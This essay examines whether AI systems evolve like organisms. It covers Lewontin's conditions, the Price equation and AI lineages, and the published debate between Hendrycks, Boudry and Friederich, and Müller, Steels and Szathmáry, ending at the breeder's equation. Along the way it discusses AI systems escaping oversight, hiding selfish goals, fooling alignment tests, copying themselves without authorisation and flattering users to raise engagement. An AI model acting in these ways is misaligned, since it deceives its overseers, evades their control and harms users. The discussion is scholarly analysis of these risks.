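# Machine evolution and biological evolution: directed selection, faster generations and self-redesign

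## What evolution requires and how AI systems meet the conditions

Biological evolution is change in the inherited traits of a population over generations. Natural selection is one of its causes. Some variants leave more copies than others in their environment, without anyone choosing which, and over time the variants that copied best make up most of the population. Breeders produce the same kind of change on purpose by choosing which dogs or wheat plants reproduce. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) run a loop that resembles breeding. They copy a model, alter the copies, test them, keep those that score well and build the next version from those. For this reason, several biologists, philosophers and AI researchers describe AI systems as evolving, and some of them draw alarming conclusions.

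Machine evolution only partly resembles biological evolution. People choose what to keep, what a model learns can pass directly to the next version, and AI systems now help build their replacements. Whether these differences matter depends on the conditions evolution requires, which biologists can state briefly but not quite neatly.

### Origins of the comparison

The English writer Samuel Butler applied the idea of evolution to machines in June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published. In "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, he treated machines as a kingdom of life with its own genera and species, described the watch as a descendant of the larger clock, and concluded that humans were creating their own successors.

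Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of trying to write an adult mind directly. The first attempt would not produce a good child machine, so experimenters would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage. An experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can also probably think of a change that would fix it, instead of waiting for a helpful random mutation.

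Four decades later, the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin predicted in *Artificial Life* (1991) that within fifty to a hundred years people would design organisms able to reproduce and evolve. They expected these organisms to have some conscious control over their reproduction, which would give their evolution a Lamarckian component, meaning that traits acquired during life would pass to descendants. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, credit the essay with two reasons for expecting very fast change. Acquired traits would be transmitted directly, and innovation would come from design instead of random variation. (The statistician I. J. Good had already argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", but his argument did not depend on evolution.) Farmer and Belin's best living example was the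 computer virus. Viruses of the time formed a family tree with clear lineages, though human programmers made nearly all of the changes.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Biologists usually take the conditions for evolution from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring tend to have similar rates. The third principle requires fitness itself, the rate at which a variant gets copied or carried into the next generation, to be heritable. Lewontin later required only a heritable trait, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, uses height to show why. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, and tall parents have tall children, the next generation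 will be taller even if height no longer brings an advantage. The usual modern conditions are therefore variation, heredity and differences in fitness.

Evolution requires neither scarcity nor organisms. Lewontin points out that when two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster makes up a growing share of the population. He also describes test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group in which bare RNA molecules evolved when supplied with a copying enzyme and raw materials. One mutant RNA resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute. Because fitness depends on the environment in this way, a claim that one AI system is "fitter" than another should name the test used to compare them.

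Variation does not have to be random either. Godfrey-Smith allows for variation that is already biased in a useful direction, and he adds that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. Directed selection, in which people breed AI systems through chosen tests, rewards or release decisions, therefore satisfies the conditions as well as selection in the wild does. Dog breeding and the spread of resistant bacteria in a hospital ward also satisfy them, so we can infer very little about how dangerous AI systems are from the fact that they meet the conditions.

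Variation is the easiest condition for AI systems to meet. Hendrycks (2023) expects agents to differ in their goals, their models of the world and their ability to plan, because armies, companies and private users want different things. This is part of his larger argument, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, that competition will favour selfish AI systems. Much variation comes from fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and traced family trees from base models to their fine-tuned descendants.

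Those trees are also evidence of heredity, because models in the same family shared more traits than models from different families, as Lewontin's condition requires. Laufer and colleagues took the traits from metadata and from model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model, so part of the resemblance may come from copied documentation. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) provides more direct evidence from the networks themselves. It reports experiments on two families of small image-recognition networks that were fine-tuned repeatedly, with each round counted as a generation. A score of similarity to the ancestor fell with every round, but descent was still detectable after several rounds, so heredity in neural networks is real but imperfect, as it is in animals.

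AI models clearly differ in fitness, since developers download, adapt and imitate some and ignore the rest. But counting offspring alone can give a misleading measure of fitness. Suppose that every individual of types A and B leaves exactly two offspring, but A takes one day and B takes two. A then doubles each day while B grows by a factor of about 1.41, so A soon far outnumbers B. Godfrey-Smith uses such a case to show that the usual wording of the conditions relies on an unstated assumption that generations are synchronized. AI developers release new versions whenever they are ready, so the fitness of AI models has to be measured as a rate per unit of time.

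Few people in the current debate deny that AI systems can meet the conditions in some form. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) assume that replication, heredity, variation and selection already exist in digital systems, and ask for a measure of a given deployment's capacity to evolve. The disagreement is over how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond to the philosopher Maarten Boudry's charge that they overstate how close it is.

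### Heredity without reproduction

A fine-tuned model has an obvious parent, but many important models are trained from scratch, starting from random numbers. This might seem to break the chain of inheritance.

Training an AI model from scratch probably doesn't break heredity. Heredity in Lewontin's sense is comparative and doesn't require a fixed standard of faithful copying. As Godfrey-Smith puts it, parent and offspring need only resemble each other more than individuals picked at random from the two generations would. Hendrycks applies this point to AI and calls it "retention". A developer who trains from scratch still reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before, so the new model resembles the old one.

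A strict biologist could object that resemblance is not enough, because heredity in the standard account runs from parent to offspring, with the parent as a special cause of the offspring's traits. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, try to do without the parent by replacing heredity with what they call memory. A population has memory if its mix of variants stays fairly stable over time, by whatever means. Their computer model has two types of unit, both produced by the environment. Each unit alters its surroundings so that they will produce more of its own type. At regular intervals the program wipes out every unit, so only the altered surroundings can influence what comes next. The type that is better at altering its surroundings can still outcompete the other.

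The model is a minimal proof of concept. It has two fixed types and no mutation, so it can show selection changing the proportions of existing types but not new types arising. Papale and colleagues also had the origin of life in mind. Still, the set-up fits surprisingly well with a laboratory that trains each new AI model from scratch. The laboratory retires the old model, but the data, code and tests that grew up around it shape its replacement.

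AI systems are also copied literally, which takes few resources. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, notes that an AI device reproduces as soon as its algorithms move to another device. But a file cannot copy itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, point out that copying a file requires an operating system, which is not part of the file. Biological viruses depend on their hosts in much the same way. This dependence means that whoever runs the machinery can stop AI systems from being copied.

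### The Price equation

A population can meet all three conditions without evolving. Godfrey-Smith gives a numerical example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, with twelve individuals. Those with more of a trait have more offspring, and the trait is strongly heritable (0.74 on a scale where 1 means differences between parents carry over in full). The trait's average does not change, because offspring tend to have slightly less of the trait than their parents, and this loss exactly cancels the gain from selection.

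An equation that George Price published in 1970 keeps the two effects apart:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the value of some trait in one variant, such as its score on a test, and z̄ is the average of z over the population. Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. The letter w stands for fitness, the number of copies that a variant leaves, and w̄ for average fitness. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait: the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when variants with high values leave more copies. Δz, without the bar, is the difference between a variant and its own offspring, and E means an average over all the parents, so E(wΔz) counts each difference in proportion to the copies that carry it. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the covariance part selection and the rest transmission.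 (His version has no w̄ in it, because he divides each fitness by the average at the start.)

Suppose three equally common variants of a model have trait values 1, 2 and 3, and leave 1, 1 and 4 copies. The average trait value and the average fitness are both 2. The average of fitness times trait value is (1 + 2 + 12)/3 = 5. Subtracting 2 × 2 gives a covariance of 1, and dividing that by the average fitness gives a selection term of 0.5. This matches the change found by counting the copies, since the six have values 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3, which average 2.5.

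If the developers also improve every copy by 0.3 before release, E(wΔz) is (0.3 + 0.3 + 1.2)/3 = 0.6, and dividing by 2 gives a transmission term of 0.3. The new average is 2.8. The first term of the equation captures the effect of selection, and the second captures the effect of deliberate redesign. The two effects are independent. With equal numbers of copies from all three variants, the redesign would still add 0.3. A loss of 0.5 in every copy would cancel the gain from selection, as in Brandon's case.

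The transmission term includes anything that makes offspring differ from their parents on average, including accidental damage and habit as well as design. Laufer and colleagues found that as models on Hugging Face descend from one another, their licences drift from restrictive commercial ones towards permissive ones, and their language support drifts from many languages towards English only. If developers tend to make those changes whenever they fine-tune, the drift would continue even if every model had the same number of descendants.

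The split between selection and transmission also depends on how the equation is written. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a version in which the covariance is calculated with the offspring's trait value instead of the parent's. Suppose that the developers improve only the best variant, by 0.3. Price's form gives 0.5 for selection and 0.2 for transmission, while the other version gives 0.6 and 0.1. The total is 0.7 either way. The split depends on the choice of population too. A developer who tries ten edits and keeps one has selected among edits, but somebody who counts only released models will classify the result as redesign. Arguments about whether AI progress is really selection or design often go wrong, I suspect because the parties have different populations in mind.

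The equation also can't be used alone to make forecasts, because it is an identity, true by definition once the quantities are known. Critics whom Gardner cites compare it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. He answers that this is the essential piece of information for someone who doesn't yet know the aim of the game. His answer seems fair, since the equation shows what to measure, but evidence is still needed to establish how fast AI evolves.

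### Four kinds of lineage

To apply these conditions to AI, we have to decide what descends from what. A lineage is a series of systems, each derived from an earlier one, and AI has at least four kinds of lineage. Biologists also separate the genotype, the inherited information, from the phenotype, the body and behaviour that interact with the environment. Other domains can use the more general terms "replicator" and "interactor". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes replicators as producing copies of themselves, and interactors as dealing with the environment as wholes, which causes some replicators to be copied more than others. In AI, the same object can have different roles in different lineages.

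| Lineage | Nearest thing to a genotype | Nearest thing to a phenotype |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the network | The model's behaviour |
| Scaffold | Code, prompts, tools and stored memory | The agent's behaviour on its tasks |
| Training recipe | Architecture, training code, data and rewards | The trained model, weights included |
| Product line | Shared code, specifications and company know-how | The product that customers use |

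Weights, the numbers set during training, form the clearest family trees. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree whose root is a model that nobody has fine-tuned, and in which every other model starts from the weights of exactly one parent. When developers merge the weights of several models, the tree becomes a network. Weights are an imperfect match for a genotype because nothing develops from them. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden, 2025) explains that a genome encodes cellular processes that build the body during development, rather than a blueprint of the body. In a neural network, the weights that are copied to a new model also compute its output. Further training therefore changes both what a model passes on and how it behaves, whereas an athlete's training doesn't change the genes she passes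 on. This makes Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit traits their parents acquired, easy in machines.

The scaffold is the code, prompts, tools and memory around a model that turn it into an agent, a system that can carry out tasks in several steps. Lo and Zhao give the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents modify their own code, evaluate the results and keep the successful changes for later generations. Unlike a biological organism, such an agent can read its own genotype, which is written as text. The underlying model comes from an outside supplier and can stay the same throughout, so most of the agent's ability may lie outside the part that evolves.

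A training recipe comes closest to a real genome, because a model develops from it. Zhang and colleagues describe John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, which kept the working machine separate from a tape that held its description. A recipe relates to the trained model in a similar way, and in this analogy the model's weights are the phenotype. What belongs to the recipe is debatable, however. Hendrycks likens reused datasets and training environments to the surroundings in which a person grows up, which would make them part of the environment, not the genotype.

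An organism's development is a better analogy for a single training run than evolution, which better describes what happens between runs. Erden describes training partly in evolutionary terms. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights step by step to reduce error, amplifies useful patterns among the random starting weights and diminishes others. But this cycle happens only once, and nothing generates fresh variation on top of what the network has already learned. A single run also has no population of networks leaving unequal numbers of copies.

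A product line, the succession of versions under one name, fits the vocabulary of evolution worst. A new version may share no weights with the old one, and no single object is passed down from version to version. Features also spread between competing products. In Hendrycks's history of web browsers, Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as its competitor Chrome. Bacteria also swap genes across species, but companies choose what to copy by studying their rivals.

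One system usually belongs to several of these lineages at once, and success in one doesn't guarantee success in another. For example, thousands of developers might fine-tune a company's openly released weights while the company's own product loses its customers. Lewontin describes a similar case in biology, a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle inside the cell multiplies at the expense of the normal kind, while any fungus left with only the abnormal kind dies.

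## Who does the selecting: nature, breeders or competing developers

One AI model may leave more copies than another because its developer picked it after months of testing, because thousands of customers found it cheap, or because nobody managed to delete it. All three cases can meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, but over many generations they would favour different traits. Much of the dispute over whether AI evolution is dangerous is about which case is the best guide to how AI will evolve.

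### From pigeons to markets

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with farm animals and pigeons because his readers already knew how much breeders could change them. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich follow his argument from there to wild nature. Darwin started with what he called methodical selection, in which a breeder chooses parents to reach a goal for the breed. He then turned to unconscious selection, in which owners keep their best animals with no plan to alter the breed. In one of his examples, two flocks of Leicester sheep had come to look like separate varieties, although both owners had bred from the same stock for over fifty years and neither had tried to change it.

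Natural selection has no chooser. When a hard winter kills the foxes with thin coats, the next generation has thicker ones. Darwin wrote that people select for their own good, whereas natural selection works for the good of the creature. A dairy cow's heavy udder benefits the farmer, but a wild animal's complex traits evolved because they helped its ancestors reproduce.

Market competition falls between natural selection and deliberate breeding. Firms imitate and make more of what sells, and products that few people buy disappear. Customers choose each product for their own reasons, but nobody chooses the overall result. The nearest thing in Darwin's scheme is unconscious selection with millions of breeders.

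| | Who sets the criterion? | Who controls copying? | Does the selector foresee the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Nobody | The organisms themselves | There is no selector |
| Unconscious selection | Owners, who want good animals now | The owners | They foresee a good litter, but not the change in the breed |
| Methodical selection | A breeder with a goal for the breed | The breeder | Yes, for the chosen trait |
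| Market competition | Each buyer separately, within the law | Firms, which make more of what sells | Buyers and firms foresee their own gains, but not the overall outcome |

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. An animal that escapes and breeds without human control has gone feral.

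### Darwinian spaces

A dairy herd and a herd of wild buffalo both meet Lewontin's conditions. To tell such cases apart, Godfrey-Smith proposed Darwinian spaces in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Each dimension of a space is a feature that affects how evolution works, and each population has a position in the space. Some populations are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, while marginal cases meet Lewontin's conditions but lack much of what lets evolution in the wild build complex adaptations.

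One dimension is the fidelity of copying, which has to be high but not perfect, since perfect copying produces nothing new. Another is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, an imaginary map on which every possible design has a location and the height of the ground represents its fitness. On smooth ground small changes have small effects, so a population can climb by many short steps, but on rugged ground most short steps sharply reduce fitness. Godfrey-Smith also asks how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on luck or circumstances. Hendrycks recalls, for instance, that Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, which accounted for part of the browser's success. A further dimension is reproductive specialisation. In most animals only eggs and sperm carry inheritance forward, but slime moulds have no such clear division of labour.

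Boudry and Friederich list several marginal cases. Empires grow at different rates but never clearly reproduce, and most computer viruses reproduce but don't mutate. AI development is marginal because innovations pass between competing companies as well as from one version to the next, which tangles the lines of descent, and because a new design can be a large jump from the old one.

Above all, intelligent agents direct AI's evolution. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used Godfrey-Smith's framework to describe how parts of human culture moved from unplanned growth towards deliberate design, a shift he called "de-Darwinizing". Boudry and Friederich think AI has already moved far in the same direction. Engineers direct variation by making changes they expect to help, and they direct selection by deciding what to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider control of selection more important, because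 a breeder who waits for random mutations still decides what the breed becomes.

A process with a marginal position in Darwinian space can still be fast or harmful, but that position limits how much we can borrow from the biology of wild populations, including the claim that evolution tends to produce selfishness.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks relies heavily on that claim. His argument runs as follows:

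1. AI systems vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, so they can evolve by natural selection.
2. Competition among companies and among states, more than the intentions of designers, will determine which AI systems spread.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about competition, which Hendrycks illustrates with a story he labels speculative. In it, companies hand tasks to AI systems because the systems are cheaper than employees. People check the output at first, but stop after months or years without a mistake. One company gets good advertising by giving its AI system detailed instructions, then finds it more efficient to ask for a new campaign and leave the details to the system. Later it gives the system a bank account. Companies that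 hold back lose business to those that don't. Eventually AI systems develop new AI systems, with generations far shorter than human ones, and the original designers' wishes hardly matter.

He supports this account with examples from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could read. AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess by playing against itself, was more general but much harder to inspect. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, then showed abilities that their developers had not anticipated. Each time, developers gave up some transparency for performance, which suggests that competition can override a property that engineers value. But an opaque system isn't necessarily selfish, so these examples support his claim about competition better than they support his conclusion.

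Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mothers will then mate sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long. For AI, he compares an agent told never to break the law with an agent told not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will adopt agents like it. People will also remove an AI system that is easy to switch off more readily than one that a company's daily operations depend on. Animals do evolve altruism, mostly where it benefits relatives or where others return the favour, but Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect humans from more capable AI systems.

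He also argues that a few careful developers would not be enough. If some build altruistic AI systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. In his view, only coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the competition and therefore the selection.

In a forum discussion, *AI and Evolution* (2023), a commenter called EJT raised a problem with the evolutionary definition of selfishness. Caring for one's own child counts as selfish because it spreads the parent's genes, but parents usually care about the child for its own sake. Similarly, an AI assistant that spread because it cared about its users would count as selfish. Hendrycks himself says that an AI system often behaves selfishly when it automates a task and leaves somebody without a job. If the word covers so much, it is nearly true by definition that selection favours selfishness. The danger then depends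 on whether AI systems spread by serving people or by exploiting them.

### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think it matters who does the selecting. They object that Hendrycks establishes natural selection in a minimal sense, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. In an appendix, Hendrycks defends ignoring the distinction on the grounds that it matters little to biological theory, a view Godfrey-Smith shares. Boudry and Friederich reply that it greatly affects which traits evolve, and those traits are what Hendrycks is trying to predict.

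In many dog breeds, people have favoured meekness and obedience, and have killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. This process involves variation, heredity and differences in reproduction, yet it produces the opposite of selfishness. People have also bred dogs to fight, so the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

So far, people select AI systems, much as breeders select dogs. As Boudry and Friederich point out, OpenAI's GPT-4 does not produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild. People decide which systems to develop, approve and release, and they will presumably try to weed out those that show signs of deceit or power-seeking. Boudry and Friederich don't conclude that domesticated AI is safe. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, and these would still be domesticated in the technical sense, because people would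 control their reproduction.

A clever system might, however, work out which traits its developers want and hide the others. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system hiding selfish motives must already be selfish, so the objection nearly assumes what it is meant to explain. For the deception to count as Darwinian, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without the developers noticing and reacting.

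This reasoning answers an argument from evolution alone. But a system could get unwanted goals in some other way, such as a flaw in its training, and would then have the same reason to hide them. Staying in operation and gathering resources are also useful for almost any goal, which is the basis of the instrumental convergence argument. Boudry and Friederich set that argument aside at the start, so their paper can show only that natural selection is an unlikely source of selfish AI, which is a weaker claim than that selfish AI is unlikely.

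Competition can also produce a dangerous product that no company wanted. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as evidence that it can favor safety instead. Airlines competed for passengers who cared about safety, and flying became much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Early critics of nuclear power expected competition to erode safety standards, yet nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than most other sources. On this evidence, competition selects for whatever customers, regulators and courts reward, which may well be safety.

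Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear reactors or aircraft. Reactor regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood kinds of failure, while a general-purpose AI system can cause harm in a great many ways. Engineers also understand aircraft far better than neural networks. The two think this puts AI developers in the position of plant breeders before modern genetics, when a new potato variety could turn out to be poisonous. But they don't think this ignorance makes selection blind in the way that favours selfishness.

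The comparison with aviation is only partly reassuring. Passengers who choose an unsafe airline risk their own lives, and plane crashes are obvious, but the user of an AI system may benefit from behaviour that harms somebody else, and successful deception goes unnoticed. When buyers neither see nor suffer the harm, regulators and courts have to provide the pressure for safety, and Boudry and Friederich admit that nobody can predict exactly what pressures they will apply.

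This holds only while people control which AI systems reproduce. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, Boudry and Friederich would expect much the same traits as Hendrycks does, and they agree that this could be a grave danger.

### The exchange in PNAS

In an April 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The Living Library reprints the abstract in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. Their distinction is nearly the same as the one between domesticated and feral AI. The two sides disagree about whether AI breeding will stay under control and how close current methods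 are to an ecosystem scenario.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that the breeding of AI systems will stay under control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives their reasoning. Farmers select animals for traits that don't affect the farmer's control, such as milk yield. But developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, and humans can control other species because humans have more of it.

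Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replied with the example of chess programs. For decades, programmers have selected them for greater cognitive capacity, and they now far surpass the best human players, but they are no harder to control than before. He argues that ability does not by itself produce a desire to dominate, and that somebody has to program that desire or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it.

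The chess example shows that a system can gain ability without gaining an inclination to escape. But chess skill is narrow and includes no understanding of people or computer security, while developers now select for general ability. Müller and his co-authors can also accept that capability brings no desire to escape, because greater capability would still remove a barrier, which would matter if the desire arose for any other reason.

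Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also pointed to deceptive behaviour that persists in language models despite ordinary safety measures, which makes it hard for a breeder to tell which systems are safe. Boudry doubts that this is deception in any deep sense. He thinks a model placed in a story about a rogue AI continues the story, much as it would declare its love in a romance. He adds that AI companies retrain models that do deceive, so deceptive models lose out, and cites Will Rinehart's argument that models have scored better on tests of alignment, the match between a system's behaviour and what people want from it. But if models can fool the tests, rising scores are weak evidence that the models have improved, because scores would also rise if developers had selected for models that behave well only when tested.

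In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry explains that he condensed his case into a commentary for PNAS. He had also published it for general readers in May, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), which mentions that both sides think the debate about AI risk pays too little attention to evolution and too much to the moment when AI reaches human-level intelligence. In its announcement, Szathmáry's institute gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence yet manipulates the behaviour of the mammals it infects.

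Müller and colleagues answered the commentary in July. Their main point was that as AI systems become more complex, developers acting as breeders have to judge them by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every million uses. A developer who runs ten thousand tests has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it happen, but a hundred million uses would cause roughly a hundred disasters.

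A rival model without the fault would almost always get the same score, so the developer's choice between the two would neither favour the fault nor remove it. In the Price equation, the covariance between this trait and fitness is close to zero. Müller and colleagues are therefore right that breeding can let a dangerous trait through, but it doesn't follow that breeding makes such a trait more common over the generations. Breeding would do that only if the trait also improved the model's scores or accompanied something that did.

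The reply also appeals to precaution. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Müller and colleagues go further, writing that because the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of human society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcomes within that range. The Rio wording leaves room to weigh a measure's cost against how much it reduces the risk, while their version leaves hardly any. They add that they and Hendrycks share an intuition that regulators should act at once. This agreement would count for more if the two groups had reached it independently, but the reply draws on Hendrycks for its argument about breeding.

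Müller and colleagues also cite tests in which AI models copied themselves, sometimes without authorisation, but they accept that this ability is not yet a result of evolution.

The original paper warned of a "Wuhan moment" for evolvable AI. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild hosts for a very long time, whereas people have bred AI systems throughout their history. Müller and colleagues agreed about the virus but said they had meant that scientists knew the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have limited them.

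A week later, Rana and Singh argued that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone can measure it. They propose an assessment of five properties:

- autonomous replication, or the ability to start new instances;
- changes that persist and pass on, such as stored memories, prompts or code;
- ways of producing variation, such as rewriting, further training or merging;
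- selection pressures, which may come from rewards, markets or the evasion of controls;
- access to the outside world, for example through web browsers, cloud computing or robots.

Developers of high-impact systems would have to keep records of descent, including memories, merged models and reward models. They could release a system only within fixed limits, such as no unsupervised self-deployment and no independent acquisition of cloud computing. Rana and Singh want the central safety question to be whether a system can become a lineage.

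Their list turns a vague contrast into properties that an auditor could check. Most of these properties are already common, though. An ordinary AI agent with a stored memory, a web browser and a developer who updates it after each round of testing has nearly all of them, but it is still in a breeder scenario. Autonomous replication separates the two scenarios much better than the other properties. Rana and Singh also state their limits mainly as prohibitions, without specifying how evolvable a system must be before it is forbidden.

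### Hard cases

Tierra comes as close to natural selection as anything people have built in a computer. The biologist Thomas Ray created it in the early 1990s as a virtual computer whose memory holds short programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. When the memory fills up, the system deletes some programs, mostly old ones, to make room. Ray started with a single program 80 instructions long, and parasites only 45 instructions long evolved from it. They had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Other programs then evolved resistance to the parasites, and some evolved to exploit them.

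Ray had set no target. He thought that selection by people could never be as creative as natural selection, because organisms under human selection are not free to invent their own ways of succeeding. He argued that freely evolving programs would find ways to exploit each other that no programmer would think of. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use results like these to argue that cheating and parasitism need very little complexity.

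Deciding which variants reproduce and being able to stop reproduction altogether are separate forms of control over copying. Ray gave up the first, but he could still have ended the experiment by turning off the computer. Selection in Tierra therefore worked as it does in an ecosystem, but the experiment was contained and its parasites were never a danger to anyone.

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and modify them. According to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", since copying is easy and many users, hobbyists and competitors shape which versions succeed. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval farmers developed their crop varieties through many separate and often unconscious choices, without a central programme. He adds that breeders with different aims should pull AI systems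 in different directions, as they have with dogs, making it less likely that one selfish type takes over.

Boudry is right that people do the selecting here. But breeders who disagree about size and coat can all want a dog that tolerates people, so the variety of dog breeds doesn't rule out selection in a shared direction. When many independent breeders have the same preference, their choices add up. Something similar has happened with open models. Laufer and colleagues found a drift from restrictive towards permissive licences on Hugging Face, which emerged from the separate choices of many developers. If most people who modify open models wanted them to refuse fewer requests, refusals would decline across the population without anyone planning it.

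Müller and his co-authors are right about the power to stop. A developer who finds a fault in a published model can't recall the copies. A breeder scenario can therefore lack the control that Ray had over Tierra, even though people choose every variant that gets copied.

**Systems tuned for engagement** meet every criterion for domestication. A company chooses the measure, such as the time users spend with a chatbot, and keeps the versions that increase it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use this example to show that later stages of selection can bring back "selfish" traits after a developer has selected for docility. They ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger drug. Boudry considers such talk of control by the product redundant. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive for profit, and he sees no need to credit cigarettes, or the genes of a fluffy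 poodle, with a strategy of their own.

His explanation is complete for cigarettes, because the companies intended the addiction. It explains less when a company wants attention and gets flattery. Suppose a chatbot learns to agree with its users, and this keeps them talking. The company's wish for profit explains why it kept this version, but it could have done so without anyone there asking for flattery or even noticing it. This is unconscious selection in Darwin's sense, since the company foresees that its measure will rise but not how. The selection isn't blind, but the users suffer from the result and had no part in choosing the measure.

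Computer viruses copy themselves without permission, so they are feral by the test of reproduction. Most of them can't evolve because they never mutate, but some alter their own code to avoid detection. Antivirus companies try to eliminate every virus, but the variants they miss keep spreading, which is a form of natural selection.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear the same effect on a larger scale. Imperfect controls on self-copying AI systems would select for the ability to evade those controls, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry accepts the mechanism, supports measures against self-replicating AI and thinks some AI systems will probably escape one day, but he denies that this would be the end of the world. Attackers and defenders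 of computers have fought for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

The record of computer viruses is only a partial guide, however, because most of them don't evolve. Rob Brooks, who summarises the PNAS paper in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, describes how a language model might work out which functions it needed to survive, then find and add the code for them, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from other lineages. Boudry also mentions an exception to his rule about extinction, since humans wiped out several species of large animals at the end of the last ice age. He answers that feral AI systems, unlike mammoths, would face opponents as capable as themselves, because people would use domesticated AI systems to hunt them.

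Escaped AI systems would also start with the traits people had bred into them. One reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs are not wolves. They may be more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick a person than to bite. An AI system bred for docility might likewise keep some of it after escaping, at least as long as docility did not reduce its chances of being copied.

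## What breeding produces besides the trait selected for

Breeders seldom change one trait alone. Some who selected hens for higher egg production also got more aggressive hens, and some who selected pigs for leanness got more nervous pigs. Geneticists can predict some of these side effects with a short equation, and the same reasoning applies when developers select AI systems by test scores.

### The breeder's equation

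The breeder's equation predicts the result of one round of selection:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average for the trait among the animals chosen as parents minus the average for the whole population. The response, R, is the offspring's average minus that same population average. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the variation in the trait that comes from the added-up effects of individual genes.

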